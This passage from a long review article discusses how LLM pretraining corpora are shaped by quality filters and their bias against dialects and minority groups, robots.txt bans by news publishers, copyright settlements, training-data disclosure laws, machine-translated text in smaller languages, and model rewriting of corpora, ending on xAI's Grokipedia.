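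The 42% figure therefore includes an unknown amount of text that isn't dialect, though its direction is probably right. Deas and colleagues also used a different program to search for grammatical features of the dialect, such as the missing verb in "he running", and every feature was rarer after the blocklist was applied.

### What has changed since

These three studies describe older tools, many of which the main open pipelines have since replaced. Li and colleagues used chatbot answers and Reddit explanations as their examples of good text. This led to an MMLU score of 29.2%, against 24.4% for an imitation of GPT-3's good examples, one of the sets they compared it with. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus that uses Li and colleagues' classifier and a second one, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. Curators have changed their idea of quality,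 but they still have to decide what counts as good text when they build a filter.

Newer filters appear no less likely to remove dialect than older ones. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web text in African American English and in mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia, the source earlier critics had singled out, as an example of good text. The researchers also measured the dialect's share of 12 corpora, and found it in 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The true drop may be less than thirtyfold, because the researchers identified the documents with the same unreliable program. It mistakes lists of rappers' names for dialect, and a filter for educational pages would remove those lists too.

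Adding more of this text would not necessarily help. The native speakers found features of the dialect in some C4 documents, but they thought 51% of those were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were corporate posts that imitated the dialect to sell things. They considered about a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 likely to reinforce stereotypes, although they disagreed widely about which ones. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspected that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

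### An audit from 2026

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) updated research on harmful-content filters in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They took about 100,000 English documents from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and extracted sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. They tested four pretraining filters: a list of slurs, the C4 blocklist, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen an assistant's prompts and answers after release.

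The C4 blocklist and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
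| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates do not give the chance that a filter removes a sentence about a given group, because Stranisci and colleagues computed them only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Suppose that 1,000 sentences mention transgender people and the filters flag 100 of them, 77 through the blocklist. Another 1,000 mention cisgender people, and the filters flag 200 of them, 97 through the blocklist. The blocklist's rates among flagged sentences are then 77% and 48.5%, close to those in the table, although it removed more sentences about cisgender people. The table shows which filters react to sentences that at least one of them flagged. To learn whether a group loses more of its text overall, the researchers would have had to include the sentences that no filter flagged.

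They also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. One was a review that described a drag queen as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. This result supports the complaint that word lists and toxicity classifiers remove a great deal of text that a reader would consider harmless.

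It is also weak evidence for a percentage. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. These are probably the harder cases, so the rate may not hold for everything the filters remove. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because most answers were "keep", their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They also judged single sentences, whereas a rule like C4's discards the whole document if it contains a listed word, so the real loss could be larger.

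The students' reasons also show that human curators bring their own beliefs. They chose to remove some advertisements for sex work because the text treated women as commodities, and to keep others because removal would make sex workers invisible. They would have removed 17 sentences as politically slanted and kept 54 because removing them would mean losing a political viewpoint. Replacing the software with human readers would change whose judgement shaped the corpus but would not make the corpus neutral.

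### Whether experts can recognise useful text

Li and colleagues found that even experts are poor at recognising which documents make a good model, whereas the argument so far assumes that curators know what they want and that their preferences are the problem. They asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to mark 499 web documents as good or bad for training, with three people judging each one. The instructions referred them to the tests the model would have to do well on. One sample answer marked a church's prayer-line page as bad, and another marked a recipe for five-spice noodles as good. On average, two annotators agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on only 281 documents.

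The researchers then checked whether filters that agreed with these judgements produced better models. They took the majority verdict on each document and measured how often a filter scored a good document above a bad one. AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a document would be helpful, matched the experts most closely, ranking about 82% of such pairs correctly. The simple fastText classifiers ranked about 73% correctly, and the best and worst of them did about equally well. Yet the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored about 28.5 on the main set of tests, while models trained on several of the fastText selections scored more than 31. On almost all of the individual tests, a filter's agreement with the experts had no apparent relation to the model's score.

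Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose text that is too uniform, but they did not test this. Their sample was small, and their models had only 1.4 billion parameters. The result still weakens the idea that a knowledgeable curator can tell good text by reading it. Supporters of filtering can answer that this is why developers should go by test scores instead of opinions. But Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks contain almost no African American English, so scores on them give developers no reason to keep text written in it.

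Other teams still treat people's ratings as the correct answer. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) used them to compare quality filters for Arabic, and *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used them to choose which language models should grade documents in 35 languages. Agreement with human readers is a reasonable goal if a curator wants a corpus people would recognise as good, but Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that it predicts test scores poorly, at least in English.

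### Whether the exclusions change the model

Defenders of filtering reply that every corpus leaves something out. Gururangan and colleagues agree, because nobody can collect a random sample of everything people have written. They ask curators to state their criteria and reasons, and to give up the idea of a general-purpose corpus. Lucy and colleagues add that some people would rather not have their writing used, so exclusion isn't always a loss to them.

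The more serious reply is that an exclusion matters only if it changes what the model does. Dodge and colleagues wrote that the blocklist would directly cause models to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but neither they nor most of the others trained a model to check.

| Study | Did it train language models on differently filtered text? |
|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | No; tested an existing model for ethnic bias |
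| Gururangan and colleagues | No |
| Lucy and colleagues | No |
| Deas and colleagues | No |
| Stranisci and colleagues | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, but compared them on general benchmarks, not on dialects or social groups |

Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers said they had not shown that this difference caused the model's bias. The comparison also covers text that C4 kept, not text that its blocklist removed.

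An exclusion of this size could have little effect, because the blocklist left more than half of the documents labelled as African American English in place. Later corpora are also much larger. Deas and colleagues count about 3.1 million such documents in Dolma and about 280,000 in C4. But size does not always make up for a strict filter. FineWeb-Edu has roughly five times as many documents as C4 and only about 16,000 in this category.

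Other experiments suggest that the effects can be real. Longpre and colleagues, for example, found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity. VentureBeat's *study finds that detoxified language models might marginalize minority voices* (2021) reports a more direct test of language, on GPT-2. After researchers trained the model further on inoffensive online comments, its perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless text in English associated with white Americans and by a factor of 4.3 on minority text. The experiment altered a finished model, small by present standards, instead of filtering its pretraining corpus.

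A direct test of the C4 blocklist would be fairly simple, because Dodge and colleagues published the corpus both with and without it. A team could train one model on each version and compare their scores on comprehension tests that use writing by speakers of the affected dialects. Native speakers would need to check the writing samples, because the program that produced the original figures often labels lists of rappers as dialect.

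## The case that supply, law and money decide what is in the corpus

Supporters and critics of quality filters are arguing about text that has already been collected. A filter can discard a page or give it more weight, but it can't add a page that no crawler fetched. People who emphasise supply therefore argue that the decisive selection happens before any filter runs. Curators use text that is cheap, within reach of their crawlers and acceptable to their lawyers. Careful reporting is expensive to produce, so its publishers have good reason to restrict access to it, whereas advertisers, campaigners and governments promoting their own account of a war are happy to give their text away.

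Suppose a pool contains $R$ pages from reliable news sites and $M$ pages from unreliable ones, and a filter keeps a share $k_R$ of the reliable pages and a share $k_M$ of the unreliable ones. The ratio of reliable to unreliable pages in the finished corpus is

$$\frac{k_R R}{k_M M} = \frac{R}{M} \times \frac{k_R}{k_M}$$

Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores that GPT-3's filter gave to reliable and unreliable news. With a filter like that, $k_R/k_M$ is close to 1, and the ratio in the corpus is almost the same as in the pool. A filter that recognised accurate reporting would make $k_R/k_M$ large and could make up for a poor supply.

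### Which news sites turn AI crawlers away

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay out by posting a file called robots.txt, which names crawlers and the parts of the site each may visit. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares how reputable news sites and misinformation sites use the file. The researchers took 4,079 sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose staff rate news outlets. The 3,369 reputable sites had high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, and none was rated as far to the left or right. The 710 misinformation sites had low ratings for factual reporting and were labelled questionable or conspiratorial. The researchers downloaded each site's robots.txt file from servers in seven regions and searched it for the names of 63 AI crawlers.

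Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and misinformation sites named 0.77. The researchers traced this gap over time using copies saved by the Internet Archive. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites barred an AI crawler. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the whole period, the share of misinformation sites that barred one rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

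| Crawler name | Operator | Reputable sites barring it, May 2025 | Misinformation sites barring it, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Google-Extended | Google | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 42.2% | 3.0% |

The CCBot figures matter most for open corpora, because most of those start from Common Crawl.

Popularity alone doesn't explain the gap, although popular sites may have more staff to maintain such files. The researchers found that the two groups looked alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites on the web but differed further down the ranking. They did not test whether an organisation's size or its way of making money explains the gap. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has more to lose from a chatbot that can retell its articles than a site whose owners want its claims to spread.

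The study counted 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, a ratio of 4.9 to 1. If every AI company avoided all sites that completely barred even one AI crawler, 1,391 reputable sites and 627 misinformation sites would remain, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. This calculation uses one organisation's mostly English-language list, and it counts sites rather than pages, although a large newspaper publishes far more pages than a small conspiracy site.

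News publishers are unusual in wanting to keep crawlers out. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) covers 569 startup websites, only 18 of which (3.2%) blocked any crawler that collects training text. Fifteen of those 18 still let in all three AI search crawlers that the researchers checked. A startup usually wants its product to appear in chatbots' answers, so promotional text remains available for training while publishers withdraw their reporting.

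### From a ban to a missing page

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured what site owners asked for. They did not check whether crawlers complied, and they had no access to the lists of sites in commercial corpora. A ban can fail to keep text out of a corpus.

Some crawlers ignore robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, although those that fetch pages for AI assistants and AI search engines complied more than most. Some sites therefore block any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. About a quarter of both groups refused ClaudeBot (24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites), while 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation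 sites refused Anthropic-AI. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to AI crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest.

A new ban also does not remove pages already archived. In September 2023 only 4.8% of the reputable sites barred CCBot, and Common Crawl had been archiving the web for more than fifteen years. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 353,000 robots.txt files from sites in an image and caption dataset built from Common Crawl named CCBot, and suggests that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Most of the 104 snapshots used for Olmo 3 also predate the wave of bans. The bans should therefore mainly affect reporting from late 2023 onwards. A model could learn about an earlier war from nearly the whole press, but about a later one from whichever outlets still allowed the crawler.

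Publishers are now trying to remove the older copies too. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the trade association Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' work and delete protected material from its datasets. The demand followed a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, which found millions of articles in the archive that readers normally have to pay for, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl replied that its crawler does not go behind paywalls or log in to sites, and that it honours robots.txt and removal requests. Both accounts could be true, because some news sites send the whole article to the browser and then cover it with a subscription notice. A crawler that doesn't run the page's scripts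 receives the article without the notice. Removal is also slow. In PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, the organisation says nobody there had ever claimed the work was "instantaneous or complete".

Publishers have begun to restrict other archives for the same reason. Nieman Lab, a journalism research group, counted more than 340 local US news sites that had limited the Internet Archive's access by May 2026, according to Techdirt's *internet archive* page. Many belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners. Researchers tracing later changes to these sites' robots.txt files may find fewer saved copies.

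### Training without the sites that opted out

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested what a model loses when its developer respects the bans. They started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every document from sites that, as of January 2025, barred at least one AI crawler on a list. This removed even pages crawled before a site introduced its ban, so it was stricter than respecting bans only in new crawls. The corpus lost 8% of its tokens, and the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell while the share of personal blogs rose.

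The team then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. A third version also left out 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which cut another 4% of the tokens.

| Training text | Average score on ten general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8% | 32.0% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% | 31.8% |

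These differences are too small to mean anything. The model trained without the opted-out sites is ahead only because it scored 5.3 points higher on one test, Winogrande. Without that test, the model trained on the full corpus is ahead by 0.3 points. Removing the news publishers also did not lower scores on questions about political claims or about facts that had changed over time.

Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to republication. They counted documents that shared a run of 50 words with an article on the New York Times website. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and still made up 0.267% after the opted-out sites were removed, mostly because other sites had reprinted the articles. A publisher can bar crawlers from its own site but has much less control over the copies.

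The model trained without the opted-out sites was, however, noticeably worse at handling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting statements that people had deliberately altered to mislead a model. For anyone concerned with error in the corpus, this weaker resistance matters more than the unchanged average. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist such falsehoods, but they did not test this separately. In another experiment, they added barred medical pages late in training, which improved the model's medical knowledge.

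This is the best evidence against the strong form of the supply argument, at least for English text. The bans removed 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens, while the educational filter that produced the dataset had already removed about 91% of FineWeb. But models this small score only a little above chance on MMLU, and few of the general tests depend on journalism. The political claims come from a dataset published in 2022, before the bans, so they can't test what a model would miss about later events. The comparison also excludes text that was never on the open web.

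### What text costs

Copyright law also affects which text a company can safely use. AP (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal but that Anthropic had acquired the books wrongfully. If other courts agree, a company's legal risk will depend more on how it obtains a book than on whether the author consents to training. Anthropic's summary of its training data lists "acquired physical texts", which suggests that it now also uses printed copies.

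The settlement gives a rough idea of what it would cost to pay for a whole corpus. If an average book is 100,000 tokens long, the 482,000 books contain about 48 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Anthropic therefore paid about three cents a token, and at that rate the whole corpus would cost around $300 billion. The payment compensated authors for piracy and was not a negotiated licence fee, so it may be a poor guide to market prices. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) reports that some authors see it as small compensation for the threat they face from AI.

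Newspapers are still in court. Publishers of nearly 400 newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026 over articles used to train ChatGPT and Copilot, according to London Mercury's *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*. In another case, reported in Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, newspaper publishers accuse Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI companies as training data. If the accusation is true, a publisher's ban on GPTBot or ClaudeBot offers only partial protection, because an AI company could buy the same articles from someone else.

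Some publishers sell their text directly to AI companies. Google pays Reddit for access to its users' posts, and OpenAI has an agreement with News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, covering current and archived articles. Such deals often also let a company show recent articles in its chatbot's answers. They can restore some of the text that a corpus loses when sites use robots.txt to block crawlers. But negotiating with thousands of small sites is expensive, so the deals favour large publishers and forums, mostly in English. They also give AI companies an advantage over open projects that can't afford them.

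In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for millions of sites, introduced a system that lets website owners set a price for each page a crawler fetches. At a tenth of a cent per page, the 252.6 billion documents that went into Olmo 3's pipeline would have cost about $250 million, most of it for pages that the filters then discarded. Charges at that level would give curators a reason to rely on sites that don't charge.

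Paying experts to write new text is even less practical on this scale. If a specialist earns $50 an hour and writes 500 tokens in that time, each token costs ten cents. A billion tokens would cost $100 million and make up one ten-thousandth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. This helps explain why the Olmo team filled more than half of its last training stage with text that models wrote or rewrote. Developers can afford human experts for small, carefully chosen sets of examples, but most of a corpus has to come from text that already exists or that software can produce cheaply.

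### Why companies keep their sources secret

A company that has found a good mixture of sources has little reason to share it with competitors. When California passed a law requiring developers to describe their training data, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech, according to Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. In *California bill will require disclosures about data used in training AI models* (2025), the law firm Jones Day advised its clients to avoid giving away trade secrets in their disclosures.

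Developers have another reason not to list the websites they scrape, since a list would help each owner decide whether to sue. AIAL points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet Anthropic's public summary did not list any of the sites it had scraped. None of the summaries that AIAL had found by August 2026 mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. These omissions are consistent with a fear of litigation but don't prove that it is the motive.

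### What the disclosure rules require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data that follows an official template. Late that year, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI and Google for describing their training data only very briefly in the documents that accompanied GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published summaries that followed the template, according to *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* in Tech Policy Press.

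Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and most of the summaries that researchers have found appeared around or after that date. AIAL had found 39 by 7 August, about half of its total in early December. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published theirs by December. The deadline seems to have increased the number of summaries more than it improved their content. The template asks for the crawled websites, which every provider had left out, and for the names of the developer's crawlers, which Mistral and some others had also left out. Website owners need a crawler's name to block it by name in robots.txt.

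AIAL also objects to vague wording, such as a statement that a developer "may use" some method to remove illegal content. It gave its highest grades to smaller projects. Two models from Pleias, a French company, received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus received an A and an A+. Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to state, among other things, when they collected their data, whether it includes personal information and whether they used synthetic data. The law covers more than the makers of the largest models. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 takes effect* (2026) advises companies that substantially modify someone else's model to check whether the law applies to them. But Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January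 1, 2026* points out that the law sets no penalties or enforcement procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published statements by the deadline, although Mondaq's *California's AI training data transparency law takes effect* notes that the statements varied in detail.

Neither law has produced enough detail for outsiders to compare the news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied with those in any leading company's corpus, so the bans' effect on these corpora is still unknown.

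### Languages with little text online

The supply argument is strongest for languages with few writers online. An English corpus can lose 8% of its tokens and still contain other accounts of almost everything. In one of these languages, machine-generated or machine-translated pages may make up much of what a crawler finds.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from 32 Common Crawl snapshots, dated 2017 to 2020, and grouped them into sets of mutual translations. People rarely translate an ordinary web page into eight languages, but software can do so at almost no cost. Translation quality fell as the number of languages rose, from an average score of 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. The researchers took this as strong evidence that software had produced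 the larger sets. On average, a sentence belonged to a set of 4.0 languages if it was in one of the ten languages with the most text, and 8.6 if it was in one of the ten with the least.

The study also found that, among sentences with at least one translation, 57% belonged to sets of three or more languages. Because the study left out untranslated sentences, this figure is not the share of the web that software translated. Just 9.4% of the English sentences in the snapshots had a translation. The researchers lacked the totals to calculate this share for the 36 languages with the least text, but they concluded from the other languages that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in smaller languages.

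Much of this text was poor before anyone translated it. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by subject. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in two languages but 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. When the researchers traced a sample of these, most came from undemanding articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that website owners produced the articles in English to earn advertising money, then had software translate them to earn more. A model trained on the translated pages would learn clumsy grammar and learn to write about the concerns of English-language advertisers instead of those of the language's speakers.

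About 3.5 million people in northern Italy and southern Switzerland speak Lombard. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker read 100 random examples from the Lombard section of each of several corpora.

| Corpus | Examples labelled as Lombard | Usable share of the sample | Implied number of usable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | about 193,000 |
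| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | about 154,000 |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | about 340 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and because the samples are small, the true numbers could be quite different. HPLT 3.0 appears to hold nearly five times as much Lombard as Glot500, but much of that text is in neighbouring languages, such as Romansh and Piedmontese, that the language classifier mistook for Lombard. The other 93% of the CulturaX sample was repetitive text, nearly all of it from short Wikipedia articles about towns and railway stations, which bots wrote from a template. CulturaX was also the only one of these corpora written mostly in eastern Lombard spelling. The researchers concluded that real text in the eastern varieties hardly exists in any available dataset. Better filters would remove the bot-written articles but could not add eastern Lombard writing.

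Wikipedia has a large influence on the training text for smaller languages because curators often treat it as an example of good text. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) applied the usual web-cleaning steps to every edition except the English one, which removed 29% of the articles. The edition in Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria, lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the Yorùbá word for "Reference". Of the 6.1 million articles in the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, 80% were near-copies of others. But 113 of the languages with the fewest resources had editions in the best of the study's four quality groups, which the researchers attribute to dedicated volunteers.

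Bots and translation tools still produce articles in some Wikipedia editions. In a set of articles on scientific, religious and other subjects, *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%) as the work of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 7% or less in most European editions. It identified bots by their usernames, so the figures are approximate. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* estimates that more than two-thirds of the longer articles in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, include machine-translated passages. Translation programs are trained on these pages, and people then use the programs to write more of them.

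Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, and its Wikipedia edition had so few competent writers that Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close it. According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in twenty years, and machine translation had often produced nonsense.

Machine translation can also help when curators choose good originals. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier work on Arabic and several Indian languages in which models trained on translated text did as well on tests as models trained on text by native writers. But translated text still covers the subjects its original authors chose. A developer could train a model on a million good English articles translated into Yorùbá and get fluent output with little information about Nigerian local politics.

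## The case for rewriting the corpus with a model

When good text is scarce, a developer can also try to improve what crawlers have already collected. A filter can only keep or discard a whole document, so if a page makes nine true statements and one false one, the filter must either keep the error or discard the nine true ones. A language model could correct the false statement and leave the rest unchanged. It could also rewrite a survivor's rambling account of a famine into clear prose that a filter for educational text would keep.

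Human editors could never correct a whole corpus. A corpus of ten trillion tokens contains roughly 7.5 trillion English words, and an editor who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250,000 years just to read it. Developers already use models to rewrite text in bulk, though for a more modest purpose than correcting it.

### How rephrasing works

The developer gives a model a web page and an instruction to restate it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common instructions. One is to rewrite the page in clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia, and the other is to turn it into a question-and-answer conversation.

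*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives examples of both. In one, the model removes the name of an unrelated chemical from the middle of a scraped sentence about plant cells. In the other, it turns a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question with a short answer.

SynPro trains its rewriting model by rewarding well-formed text, faithfulness to the source document, and content that the model being trained on the rewrites has not yet learned. Faithfulness means agreement with the page, so if a page gives the wrong year for a treaty, the rewriter gets no reward for correcting it and may lose reward by doing so. Ordinary rephrasing is therefore meant to restate a page's claims in better prose, whether or not they are true, and its successes are not evidence that models can correct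 a corpus.

### The gains from mixing

Yu and Xiong trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the amount of text usually recommended for their size. Some models trained on that text repeatedly, while others also trained on SynPro's rewrites of it. Judged by scores on nine tests, the text with its rewrites matched 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh human text as the repeated text alone did. With the rewrites, the two larger models also beat models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh text. These models are small, but the largest developers also expect to run short of good text.

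Rewriting can also make low-quality pages useful for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports competitive results from rephrased low-quality pages, as long as the training mix also included good original text. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a mixture of the best raw pages and the best rewritten ones beat the best raw pages alone on MMLU and on a broader set of tests. Rewritten text alone did worse than the best raw text at all three scales tested.

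A developer who wants these gains therefore has to keep original text in the training data, along with its errors. Even if a rewriter removed a falsehood from every page it handled, the training data would still contain it in the original versions.

### Facts lost and invented

A model that hasn't been trained for faithfulness often departs from the text it rewrites. Yu and Xiong found that their untuned model's reformatted text was faithful to its source only 34.8% of the time. Training raised this to 96.1%, but at that rate about 39 million of every billion rewrites would still be unfaithful.

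*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) counts individual facts in medical notes before and after rephrasing.

| Rewriting model | Rewritten facts that the original supports | Original facts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all notes | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Llama, notes over 2,000 words | 90.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama, long notes rewritten in pieces | 86.8% | 79.4% |
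| Mistral | 97.2% | 81.2% |

Omission was the larger problem, especially in long notes. Rewriting these notes in pieces preserved far more facts but also introduced more unsupported ones. The models most often misread the clinical context, but they also mistook blood pressure for breathing rate and made up names and dates where the hospital had removed the real ones. Clinical shorthand is harder to read than most web pages, so error rates may be lower elsewhere. But web pages also shrink when rewritten, though some of what they lose is surely padding. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), pages rewritten as Wikipedia articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source corpus.

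Models make more mistakes when they write new documents than when they restate old ones. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) had a model write new documents related to real ones and found factual errors in 15.1% of the new documents. In a larger run with more real training text, the rate fell to 8.7%, slightly above the rate in real documents.

### Model collapse

Another danger is model collapse. Yu and Xiong cite research showing that rare content gradually disappears when each generation of models trains on text from the one before. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 documents, one of which mentions a massacre, and then writes 1,000 new ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on the new documents can't learn about the massacre.

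Rephrasing reduces this risk because the model rewrites each document separately, including the report of the massacre. Keeping the originals reduces it further. Yu and Xiong found that SynPro's text kept the overall variety of the human corpus. The risk is greater for a developer who discards the originals or unknowingly collects model-written pages from the web.

### The plan for Grok

In June 2025 Elon Musk planned to have the next version of Grok, the language model made by his company xAI, "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*. xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk's reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

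He later described the method on a podcast, according to Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*. Grok would answer the question "What is true, partially true, false, or missing in this page?" and then rewrite the page accordingly. It would do the same for books and websites. Unlike a rephraser, Grok would be meant to change what its source says.

No public document shows that xAI has trained a model on a rewritten corpus. The best evidence comes from the summaries of training data that European law requires. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published in July, lists publicly available internet data, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", as the primary source. It also mentions synthetic data for "targeted training objectives". In August the company, by then renamed SpacexAI, updated the document for Grok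 4.6. The updated version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), adds that Grok 4.3 wrote some of the synthetic data. It also says that models supply examples for coding and reasoning and fill gaps in languages and subjects with little text. Neither version mentions a rewritten corpus.

The summaries are too vague to rule one out. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index, marks xAI's training-data items as not disclosed. Musk has talked more about other data. Hong (2026) reports in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that Musk told SpaceX employees they would be Grok's "parents" as it trained on company data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports a plan to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX has produced in 25 years (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026.

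### Grokipedia as a test

xAI did have Grok rewrite an encyclopedia. It launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", as Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, recounts. This is close to the June plan on a small scale, except that readers can see the output.

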